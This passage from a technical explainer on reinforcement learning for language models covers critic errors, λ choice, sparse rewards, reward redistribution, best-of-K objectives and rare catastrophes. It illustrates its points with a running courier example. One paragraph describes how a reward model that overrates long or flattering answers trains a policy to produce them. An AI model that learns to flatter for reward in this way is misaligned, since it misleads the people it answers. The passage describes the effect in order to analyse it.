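The test of separate λ values is also hard to interpret. The run without separate values reached 29.4% accuracy, but it matches the run with λ = 1 for both policy and critic on three of the four reported measures. If they are the same run, the test shows that the policy did better with λ below 1, which is some evidence for bootstrapping, but it does not show how a low λ affects the critic.

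Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

An answer of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998. They also made four changes unrelated to the critic, and removed the changes one at a time. These are the results for the critic and λ on the 2024 AIME:

| Version | Score |
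|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

DAPO, which uses a group baseline, scored 50. Removing each of VAPO's three changes on its own lowers its score by 49, 27 and 15 points. These drops total 91 points, but only 55 points separate VAPO from ordinary PPO, so the changes depend on one another. Training apparently fails when the critic starts out badly wrong, whatever else the designer does.

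VAPO still relies heavily on its critic. With α = 0.05, the final reward has a direct weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, in the first token's advantage, however long the answer is. The reward has a noticeable direct effect only on tokens in roughly the last tenth of the answer. VAPO's success therefore suggests that a well-trained critic can be good enough to learn from even if it is far from exact.

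### Critics that miss the turning points

Even with a pretrained critic, VC-PPO's lead over methods without a critic shrank during training until it was marginal, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). Other studies from 2026 suggest this is because critics' estimates tend to reflect too little of what happens within an answer.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with the results of many fresh continuations from the same points. The true chance of success often jumped from one step to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This problem, which they call value flattening, also occurred in a simple maze with a slippery floor and got worse as they enlarged the maze. *Hista and Numca* used a similar test and found that PPO's critic regularly degenerates into a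 simplistic baseline.

*Start Classifying* (2026) used 256 continuations per point and found that the critic overrated text that was likely to fail and underrated text that was likely to succeed. A critic trained to choose among ranges of values, instead of predicting a single number, had almost none of this bias.

To see what a flat critic does, suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of success, makes a mistake that lowers it to 0.1, and later gets the answer wrong. The mistake has an advantage of −0.5. A critic that says 0.5 throughout gives the following scores:

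- With λ = 0, the mistake scores 0 and the last token scores −0.5, because only there does the critic's prediction meet the actual result.
- With λ = 1, every token scores −0.5, much as it would with a group baseline.

In the first case, the penalty falls on a token that wasn't the mistake. In the second, the critic uses memory and computing time without helping to identify where the model went wrong.

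Li and colleagues offer two explanations for flattening. When the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, the critic has the same target R at all T positions of an answer. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

where vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ the average prediction. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Averaged over many answers, the loss is still lowest when every prediction equals the true value, so a perfectly flexible critic with enough data would not be flat. The penalty matters because real critics have limited data and see most texts only once. Their second explanation is that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so the updates from them are nearly identical and push their values in the same direction.

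Their remedy is to train the critic on only three widely spaced positions in each answer. This reduced the critic's error in estimating how values varied within an answer by 36% when measured 30% of the way through, 11% at 60%, and 21% at 90%. Policies trained with this critic also improved, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### How much to rely on the critic

A higher λ reduces the bias from all of these errors but lets in more noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured both effects in terms of the direction of the update. Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient, and equals 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the update from one run, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B runs, the expected cosine between the update and the true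 gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while a method without a critic has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 runs per update, the cosines are 0.46 with the critic and 0.30 without it, so the critic helps. With 10,000 runs, they are 0.79 and 0.95, so the method without a critic is better.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The results mostly followed this pattern:

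- On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 answers. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO.
- For agents that carry out long tasks at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.
- GRPO overtook PPO in six of seven settings when PPO relied heavily on its critic. When PPO relied on it only lightly, most comparisons ended in a tie or a continued lead for PPO.

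The explanation was also checked on a simulated running robot, using a reference gradient computed from about two million runs. PPO's updates were always less well aligned with this gradient than GRPO's, and the gap grew during training when PPO bootstrapped heavily. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. These measurements don't cover language models, and the command-line results come from a single training run per setting.

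*ABC* (2026) describes a similar reversal within one training run. At first, using a network's learned advantages directly in the policy gradient worked better than an unbiased method that used them only to reduce noise, but later the critic's bias appeared to limit performance.

The evidence on removing bootstrapping (λ = 1) is mixed. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, λ = 1 did as well as light bootstrapping at every batch size. In Yuan and colleagues' AIME runs, it scored 12 points below λ = 0.99. Long answers have more noise to remove, which could explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Designers have less need to trust the critic when they can use large batches, but may have to accept some bias when each run takes a lot of compute.

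### Better critics

Pretraining gives the critic a reasonable starting point, but the policy then changes and the critic has to adapt. Including answers from other policies in the pretraining data can help prepare it. *S3AC* (2026) compared a critic pretrained on policies of different strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy. The critic pretrained on varied policies was more accurate early in training, and the policy trained with it ended up better, although the other critic gradually caught up in accuracy. More pretraining is not always better. Yuan and colleagues got better AIME results from 100 steps than from 50 or 150, and suspect that the critic had begun to overfit by 150.

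Another option is to use several critics. If their errors are independent, averaging k of them divides the variance of the error by k. But critics trained on the same runs, with the same targets, are likely to share their worst errors. Averaging flat critics gives another flat critic, and none will predict a disaster that never occurred in those runs. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) instead randomly perturbs copies of the critic and searches among them for one that fits better, to escape poor solutions where ordinary training gets stuck. This improved returns on standard robot tasks with little extra computation, but it can't correct an error in the data that the critics are fitted to.

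A more promising approach is to show the critic something the policy can't see, such as the correct answer. The critic can use this information because it is needed only during training. Wei and colleagues note that such a baseline adds no bias if it meets the same independence condition as the courier's traffic report. A reference solution written in advance meets this condition, but the model's own finished answer does not.

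A critic that sees the solution to a mathematics problem can judge whether a step is going the right way without first having to solve the problem, even though the solution adds no information in principle, because the problem determines it. In *VASPO* (2026), critics that saw the answer or a full solution had lower error and higher explained variance at the end of pretraining than one that saw neither. *Le Critique* (2026) found higher explained variance in every environment it tested, and the largest gain in reward in Sudoku, where the critic had also improved most. The gain in reward is the stronger evidence, because explained variance is a poor measure of how well a critic compares steps within an answer.

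### When the critic sees less than the agent

The opposite situation is more dangerous. Suppose the courier has learned to take the risky route on 90% of hard days but only 10% of easy ones. The critic sees the route and the pay, but not the conditions. Easy and hard days are equally common, so the averages it learns are

- risky: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4
- safe: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

The risky route appears to be worth 4.8 less only because the courier saves it for hard days, when pay is low anyway. It is better by 2 on hard days and worse by 2 on easy ones, and a courier who chose by coin toss would average 6 on both routes. This is called confounding, where conditions missing from the record affect both the choice and the result.

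How much harm this does depends on how we use the critic. It can supply the average pay over all days, now 6.8, as a baseline for the actual pay, or its pooled averages of 4.4 and 9.2 can replace the actual pay. The table shows the average score of each choice.

| Day | Route | True advantage | Actual pay − 6.8 | Pooled average − 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Safe | +0.2 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Easy | Risky | −1.8 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
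| Hard | Safe | −1.8 | −4.8 | +2.4 |
| Hard | Risky | +0.2 | −2.8 | −2.4 |

With the actual pay, the right route always scores 2 points higher than the wrong one. The baseline is too low on easy days and too high on hard ones, which makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct. With the pooled averages, the safe route scores 4.8 points higher every day, so the courier unlearns the right choice on hard days.

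Recording the conditions would fix the problem, but some estimates would still be poor because the courier makes a safe delivery on only one hard day in ten. *IADD-TR* (2026) proves that when an agent learns from stored experience, the critic's errors for such rare actions have an amplified effect on the policy gradient.

### Can advantages reduce confounding?

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that using advantages can protect an agent from a related error. In one test, an agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it almost always has the key by the time it nears the door. The agent can then learn to ignore whether it has the key and act on its location alone. If it later starts beside the door without the key, it goes to the door but can't open it. Here the agent's habits created a correlation between two parts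 of the state, while the courier's created one between the state and the action.

Suppose the critic sees only the location, written Φ. Its value V(Φ) is then an average over all the combinations of key and action that occur there. For one combination with probability P, let Q̃ be the average Q of the others. Then V(Φ) = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, and so

Q − V(Φ) = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

The more common a combination is, the closer its advantage is to zero. When the agent moves at random, it has the key on 83% of its visits to the square by the door. Moving toward the door from there has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. When the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. Moving toward the door with the key then hardly changes the policy, while the rare mistake of doing so without the key has a large effect. If the agent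 learned from Q instead of the advantage, the moves with the key would keep pushing it toward the door, and the moves without the key would contribute nothing.

Subtracting V does not change the expected gradient, so its benefit comes from the noise in limited batches, which may contain no examples without the key. Suau tested this in three small grid worlds with ten runs each. When forced off their usual path, agents trained on advantages did well, while agents trained on Q did poorly. Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in two of the three worlds. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, as most PPO implementations do, removed the benefit in the key task because it enlarges the small advantages again.

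This is consistent with the courier's case, because Suau assumes that Q comes from actual runs in the full state and that only V ignores part of it. That is the fourth column of the courier's table, where the comparison within each day stays correct. Suau points out that the theorem no longer holds if a critic that can't see the key also estimates Q. The agent is then in the situation shown in the last column. GAE with λ below 1 lies between these two cases, since it combines actual rewards with the critic's values. Suau's worlds were designed to bring out the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

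### An accurate critic of a faulty reward

So far, the error e has been the difference between the critic's estimate and the true expected reward. If the reward itself is wrong, a critic with e = 0 is wrong in the same way. Suppose a payroll program mistakenly adds 3 to the reward for every trip on the risky route. On easy days, the risky route now averages 11 and the other route averages 10, so a courier who chooses each half the time has V = 10.5. The risky route's exact advantage is +0.5, although it really earns less than the other route.

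The same applies to language models trained on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic estimates an answer's expected quality under the reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reward model as a fixed proxy for quality, while the critic keeps adapting to the policy. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, a better critic predicts the excess reward more accurately, and the resulting advantages train the policy more efficiently to produce such answers. Setting λ = 1 does not help, because it replaces the critic's estimates with rewards from the same flawed model.

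## Sparse and delayed rewards

Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from if it is rare or late. When every attempt fails, the agent has no success to compare the failures with. Later events also affect a delayed reward, which makes it hard to tell how much an earlier decision contributed.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a language model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and is trained on groups of 16 attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%. The average reward in such a group is 0, so every score is 0. An attempt that went wrong only in its last line gets the same score as one that made no sense from the start.

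Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from the policy gradient and call it gradient sparsity. The update shrinks with the standard deviation of the rewards, so they expect the problem to grow as the model starts to solve or fail each prompt consistently. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight. In each case, the attempts' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions, which is the maximum possible for groups of two. This result measures how much the contributions overlap, not how many groups had uniform rewards.

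A better baseline would not help when successes are rare. If p is the success rate and b the baseline, successes contribute (1 − b)∇p to the expected gradient and failures contribute b∇p. If p is 0.001, the exact baseline is also 0.001, so 99.9% of the expected gradient comes from successes, which occur in only one of every 1,000 attempts on average. Reruns from intermediate steps don't help either if they all fail.

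Larger groups only look more efficient. With 64 attempts, the share of all-fail groups drops to 93.8%, but each group costs four times as much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, give the expected number of attempts per mixed group as

G / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ)

which is close to 1/p when successes are rare. Here it is about 1,000 for either group size.

Training on a uniform group can still change the model if the trainer adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates.

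### Dynamic sampling

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard uniform groups and draw more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups, a method they call dynamic sampling. They were mainly concerned with prompts the model always solves, which become more common during training and leave fewer useful groups in each batch. When they added dynamic sampling to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50. But this was the last of five cumulative changes, so the effect of dynamic sampling alone is unknown. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the longest answers largely determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer updates.

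The discarded attempts still use computation. For each place in the batch, *ReToolSQL* (2026), a system for writing database queries, generates 192 attempts, 16 at each of 12 candidate prompts, and keeps only 16. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that published training curves often count only the updates, when there may have been five times as many rounds of sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more computation without improving accuracy. However, it explains this result by saying that the filter removes correct answers from within a group. DAPO drops whole groups, so the paper may have tested a different method.

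Dynamic sampling does little for the hardest problems, because it mostly replaces them with easier ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images, in groups of eight. When training reached the 9×9 puzzles, 99.7% of DAPO's groups were uniform in accuracy, which works out at about 2,700 attempts per mixed group. Their alternative is a curriculum that trains on a difficulty level only while the model solves 30% to 80% of its puzzles. With the curriculum, 54.7% of groups were uniform at the same stage, or about 18 attempts per mixed group. Final accuracy was:

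| Method | All puzzles | 9×9 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.540 | 0.086 |
| Curriculum | 0.586 | 0.219 |

Plain GRPO reached 0.427 overall, so dynamic sampling did help on average.

Models also learn hard problems slowly for reasons other than missing signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 slow-learning prompts through five training runs. All of them produced some mixed groups, with both successes and failures, and 22.4% produced at least as many as the average prompt the model did learn. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and its share of all-fail problems, but weaker models would fail more problems whatever the cause of their weakness.

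### Finding a first success

If a problem is hard but solvable, the trainer can make more attempts at it. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly 26.5% of the time, but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. One version of their method gives each prompt a number of attempts proportional to 1/√p, where p is a running estimate of the prompt's success rate. They report learning up to twice as fast as GRPO for the same total number of attempts. Part of that speedup may come from the method's different objective, the average logarithm of the success rate, which gives hard prompts more weight.

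Other problems earn no reward even after many attempts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO's training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. Rewarding more varied word choice made the text more random but didn't help the model solve more problems. Mixing in easier problems sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained only on hard ones. Qu and colleagues think this is because training concentrates on problems that already earn rewards. The Sudoku curriculum avoided this, perhaps because it moved on from the easy puzzles and all its puzzles follow the same rules.

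Showing the model the beginning of a written solution and letting it continue did work. After this training, it solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts, without the hint. On hard MATH problems, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) measured an average reward of 0.091 with no hint and 0.790 with the full solution. A full solution leaves little to work out, so *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the hint to keep the success rate near a target. Kakade and Langford's advice to start runs from a wide spread of states is based on the same idea. These hints require someone to already have a solution.

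### How delay increases the number of samples

Now suppose the courier makes k more deliveries after the first one, and the employer pays a single sum at the end of the day. In easy conditions, the safe route is still worth 2 more than the risky one on average. But each later delivery adds a variance of 40 to the day's pay. If the courier tries each route on n days, the difference between the two averages has a variance of

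(96 + 40k)/n + 40k/n = (96 + 80k)/n

The gap of 2 is two standard errors wide when n = 96 + 80k:

| Later deliveries | Days needed with each route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 10 | 896 |
| 100 | 8,096 |

In general, let d be the difference between two actions' Q-values, v the sum of their own variances, and σ² the variance that each later step adds. Then

n = 4(v + 2kσ²) / d²

The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to the delay, as long as the later events are independent. If one chance event shifts all the later rewards in the same direction, the variance it adds grows with k². A delay in which nothing random happens adds no variance.

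Discounting can make the number of samples needed grow exponentially with the delay. A reward that arrives k steps after a decision is scaled by γᵏ, while noise from earlier steps shrinks less. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the reward shrinks to 0.37 of its original size, so the agent needs 7.5 times as many samples even if the noise stays the same.

An accurate critic would remove most of the later noise, but delay also makes the critic harder to train. In one-step learning, information about a reward moves back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the critic's bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

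### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also reward progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. For example, an agent that earns a bonus whenever it reaches a checkpoint may keep walking in and out of it.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end of a run, and adds to each step's reward

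F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

With γ = 1, leaving the checkpoint now costs exactly what reaching it earned. Over a whole run, the additions telescope:

Σ γᵗFₜ = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every run from the same start, so the best policy stays the best. It subtracts Φ(s) from both Q and V, so the advantage doesn't change. Substituting the new values into the definition of B shows that the luck term doesn't change either, so shaping removes no luck from the environment. In a method that uses the full return, Gₜ becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), so the potential is a baseline. Shaping can help more in a method that bootstraps. If Φ equaled V, the shaped reward would be the TD error and the critic would have nothing left to learn.

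Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping is equivalent to choosing the agent's initial values. Take two agents that use Q-learning with a table of values. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every Q at 0, and the other receives none and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make the same updates, because the potentials cancel:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[max Q(s′, ·) − Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

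Their values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so agents that choose by comparing actions behave identically. The potential is a first guess at the values, so a good one speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down until experience corrects it.

Potential-based shaping does not help when every attempt in a group fails. With γ = 1, each attempt's total reward is R − Φ(s₀), so the failures still tie. To separate them, the designer has to give partial credit that remains in the total reward, which changes the goal. Li and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct Sudoku grids reinforced answers that satisfied some of the rules while breaking others.

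### RUDDER and its successors

RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes the delayed reward across the steps of a run. A recurrent network predicts the final return at every step of a completed run. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the actual return. Because the total stays the same, the best policy does not change.

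In the ideal case, with no discounting and all the original reward at the end, a step's new reward is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = Aₜ + Bₜ₋₁

This is the action's advantage plus the luck from the step before, whereas the TD error, Aₜ + Bₜ, includes the luck that follows the action. For the courier's three-delivery day from the earlier table, with all the pay arriving in the evening, the new rewards would be +22, +2 and −10, with a final correction of −4. They add up to the day's pay of 10. The second delivery gets +2 even though the risky route was the wrong choice, because conditions had just turned out to be easy, which was worth +3. That luck came before the choice and is the same for either route, so a baseline can remove it and leave the true advantage of −1. However, this requires exact predictions of Q, which the courier doesn't have.

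Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task in which only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The correct pair gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gave 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than bootstrapping methods with λ = 0.9, and also faster than potential-based shaping, even though the potentials came from RUDDER's own redistribution. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. It did considerably better in four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards. They caution that the network performs poorly on very long sequences and can create misleading rewards. RUDDER also needs runs with different returns, because if every run earns zero, there is nothing to redistribute.

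*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler successors. One fits a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the return. Another gives every step an equal share, much as GRPO gives every token the same score. A third fits the rewards on random subsets of steps, which takes less computation but loses some accuracy. VinePPO, a method for language models, also scores a step by the change in expected result, but it estimates that change from reruns.

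### Counting only the best attempt

Another response to rare success is to change the objective. People often sample several answers from a language model and keep one that passes a check, so some trainers maximise pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. When rewards aren't binary, the equivalent is max@K, the expected reward of the best of K attempts.

This changes which action is good. Suppose K couriers face easy conditions with independent traffic, and only the highest pay among them counts. If all take the safe route, the highest pay is always 10. If all take the risky route, it averages 20 × (1 − 0.6ᴷ), which is 8 for one courier, 12.8 for two and 17.4 for four.

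The score of an action is now its expected improvement over the best of the other attempts:

E[ max(r − W, 0) ]

where W is the highest reward among the other K − 1. For two couriers who each choose a route by coin toss, W is 20, 10 or 0 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The safe route then scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the risky route scores 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20) = 4.4. After subtracting the average of 3.7, the risky route has an advantage of +0.7 and the safe route −0.7. Under the ordinary objective, they were −1 and +1.

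The signs are reversed because a result below W doesn't lower the score, however bad it is, while a result above W counts in full. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out an action's rewards without changing their average can never lower its score. An action with a lower average reward can also score higher, as the risky route does here. The best policy for two couriers takes the risky route 77% of the time, although this lowers each courier's average reward from 10 to about 8.5.

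With right-or-wrong rewards, the effect is different. The gradient of pass@K for one prompt is

K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ ∇p

so it points in the same direction as before, and only the weight of the prompt changes. The preference for variety appears when comparing policies across prompts. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@2 of 0.75, while one that always solves the first and never the second has 0.5, although both have the same average accuracy.

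Training on pass@K provides no signal when every attempt in a group fails, because there is no success to compare with the failures. When Qu and colleagues tried it, it made no more of their hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of K gave worse results.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) examines how to estimate the advantage under these objectives. An earlier method, PKPO, scores each attempt by its estimated improvement to the best-of-K result, without subtracting the average improvement. The expected gradient is correct, but no score is negative, which has the same effect as a baseline that is too low. Subtracting the other attempts' average improvement introduces bias, because those improvements were measured partly against the attempt being scored. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate them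 without that attempt. The resulting score is the average best-of-K result over sets of K attempts that include this one, minus the average over sets that leave it out.

For a group of four attempts and K = 2, the scores are:

| Correct attempts | Ordinary RLOO, correct / wrong | Best of two, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.33 | +1.00 / −0.33 |
| 2 | +0.67 / −0.67 | +0.33 / −0.33 |
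| 3 | +0.33 / −1.00 | 0 / 0 |

When three of the four attempts are correct, every pair includes at least one success, and this remains true after leaving out one of the successes. The group therefore produces no update, even though one attempt failed.

Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using K = 2. On five sets of mathematics problems, their method improved the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts by 2.4% and 5.2% over PKPO. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts. At the end of the smaller model's training, a proxy for gradient variance was 77.4% lower than with PKPO. They calculated the proxy from the optimiser's running averages because measuring the variance directly would have taken too much computing.

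A best-of-K objective makes sense when a reliable check can pick out the successful attempt and failed attempts do little harm. It suits a model that writes mathematical proofs for a proof checker, but not an agent that sends payments, because the agent can't undo its failed attempts.

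## Rare catastrophic outcomes

An agent learns nothing from most batches when successes are rare, but when disasters are rare, most batches mislead it, because a dangerous action that usually earns a high reward looks better than a safe one until the disaster happens.

Suppose the courier can drive fast or slowly. A slow drive is worth 0. A fast drive saves time worth 1, but one fast drive in 10,000 also ends in a crash that costs 100,000. On average,

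Q(fast) = 1 − 100,000 / 10,000 = −9

If the courier chooses each speed half the time, V = −4.5, so driving fast has an advantage of −4.5.

### A record without a crash

The chance that 1,000 fast drives include no crash is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%. From such a record, a critic can only learn that a fast drive earns 1:

| Quantity | Crash-free record | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Q(fast) | 1 | −9 |
| Q(slow) | 0 | 0 |
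| V | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Advantage of driving fast | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Luck in a fast drive without a crash | 0 | +10 |

Every fast drive without a crash includes 10 points of good luck, because the courier receives 1 from an action worth −9. The fitted critic removes none of this luck from the estimates. Half of it raises V from −4.5 to 0.5, and the other half raises the advantage from −4.5 to +0.5, which wrongly credits the courier's luck to skill.

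This critic error affects only one of the two actions, so it biases the policy gradient. Setting λ = 1 does not help, because the actual rewards contain no crash either, and another 1,000 reruns would most likely contain none.

Averaging is still correct in the long run. Over 1,000 fast drives, the average pay is +1 with probability 90% and −99 or lower otherwise. The expected value of that average is −9, but no single record of 1,000 drives gives an estimate close to −9. The courier needs about 30,000 fast drives for a 95% chance of at least one crash. Because the pay has a standard deviation of 1,000, it takes about 49,000 fast drives before the deficit of 9 equals two standard errors.

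Showing that fast driving is safe enough would take even longer. Driving fast is worthwhile only if fewer than one fast drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, and the courier would need about 300,000 fast drives without a crash to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

### When the crash happens

Let θ now control the probability of driving fast, which is 0.5, and take the baseline of 0.5 from the crash-free record. Every decision without a crash then moves θ by +0.25, toward driving fast, whichever speed the courier chose. A crash moves it by

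(−99,999 − 0.5) × 0.5 ≈ −50,000

which outweighs almost 200,000 ordinary updates. The average update is −2.25, the correct gradient, but it depends almost entirely on an event that occurs once in 20,000 decisions.

A step that large can ruin a neural network, so many trainers standardise the scores across each batch, as GRPO does within a group. This limits how much any one sample can count. Suppose N − 1 rewards in a batch are equal and one is lower by L. The mean is then L/N below the common value, which puts the outlier L(N − 1)/N below the mean. The standard deviation is L√(N − 1)/N, so the outlier scores

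−[L(N − 1)/N] / [L√(N − 1)/N] = −√(N − 1)

Subtracting the batch's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels out the size of a single large loss. In a batch of 1,000 where the other 999 rewards are equal, one crash scores about −31.6 whether the penalty is 100,000 or a million. No set of rewards in a batch of that size can produce a more extreme score.

GRPO's score for a lone failure in a group is an example, and a formula in *SPPO* (2026) gives the same value. With two attempts the limit is 1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that standardising then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The limit also depends on which samples the program pools. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, for which the limit is (n − 1)/√n. This is 1.5 if the program pools four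 complete runs, and about 14 if it pools the 200 steps in them. The measured scores were between 5 and 9 in size, which exceeds 1.5, so the program must have pooled steps.

Standardising can do more than hide the size of a loss. For the courier, it reverses the direction of learning. These are the average updates per decision in batches of 1,000 decisions:

| Batch | Probability | Not standardised | Standardised |
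|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 95.1% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| One crash | 4.8% | −49.75 | −0.016 |
| Average over all batches | | −2.25 | +0.47 |

The trainer divides by 0.5 when a batch has no crash and by about 3,160 when it has one, so the crash-free batches dominate the average update. Adding more batches of this size doesn't change that. By the same calculation, a single batch has to contain roughly 100,000 decisions before the average update discourages driving fast.

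Related problems have appeared in language model training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise most on prompts whose rewards vary little. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that learn to predict random outcomes and found that GRPO made them overconfident, but that they were well calibrated without the division by the standard deviation.

Dividing every batch by the same fixed number would keep the gradient's direction correct, but a single crash would then dominate the update again.

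### Making the event common in a simulator

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, simulate the event more often than it really happens and correct for the difference. If ε is the event's true probability and ε̂ its probability in the simulator, each result gets a weight:

- ε/ε̂ if the event happened
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not

This is the same kind of correction as the importance ratio for attempts sampled from another policy, but applied to the environment's random choices.

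If the simulator makes half of all fast drives crash, each crash has a weight of 0.0002 and contributes −20, while an ordinary fast drive has a weight of about 2 and contributes +2. The average is still −9, but the standard deviation falls from 1,000 to 11, so about six simulated drives give the same precision as 49,000 real ones.

Frank and colleagues' method adjusts ε̂ during learning, based on how much the event contributes to each state's value. They tested it on random problems with ten ordinary states and an event of probability 0.001. Ordinary TD learning got 2,300 steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of at least one event, but its errors were still larger.

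They also evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network connecting ten cities, in which each link fails about once every four years. The method settled on a simulated failure rate of about once every 54 days per link. Its estimates converged quickly, while those of ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

Both tests evaluate only a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, which also improves the policy. Frank and colleagues also assume that the event does not depend on the agent's action. The courier's crash does depend on it, but the weights still work the same way if the simulator can change the crash rate of fast drives.

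A more serious limitation is that the designer must know which event to simulate and how likely it is. If the designer wrongly believed that only one fast drive in 200,000 ended in a crash, the weighted average would be 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

### Directing tests toward failures

Often nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, train a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns mostly from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often.

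To find a failure, the tester draws many starting situations and runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, the tester samples risky situations more often and corrects for this with importance weights. An inaccurate predictor makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the predicted risk is never zero where failures are possible.

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated car, where any collision with a wall was a failure, and a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stay standing. The first two rows show medians over five agents:

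| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
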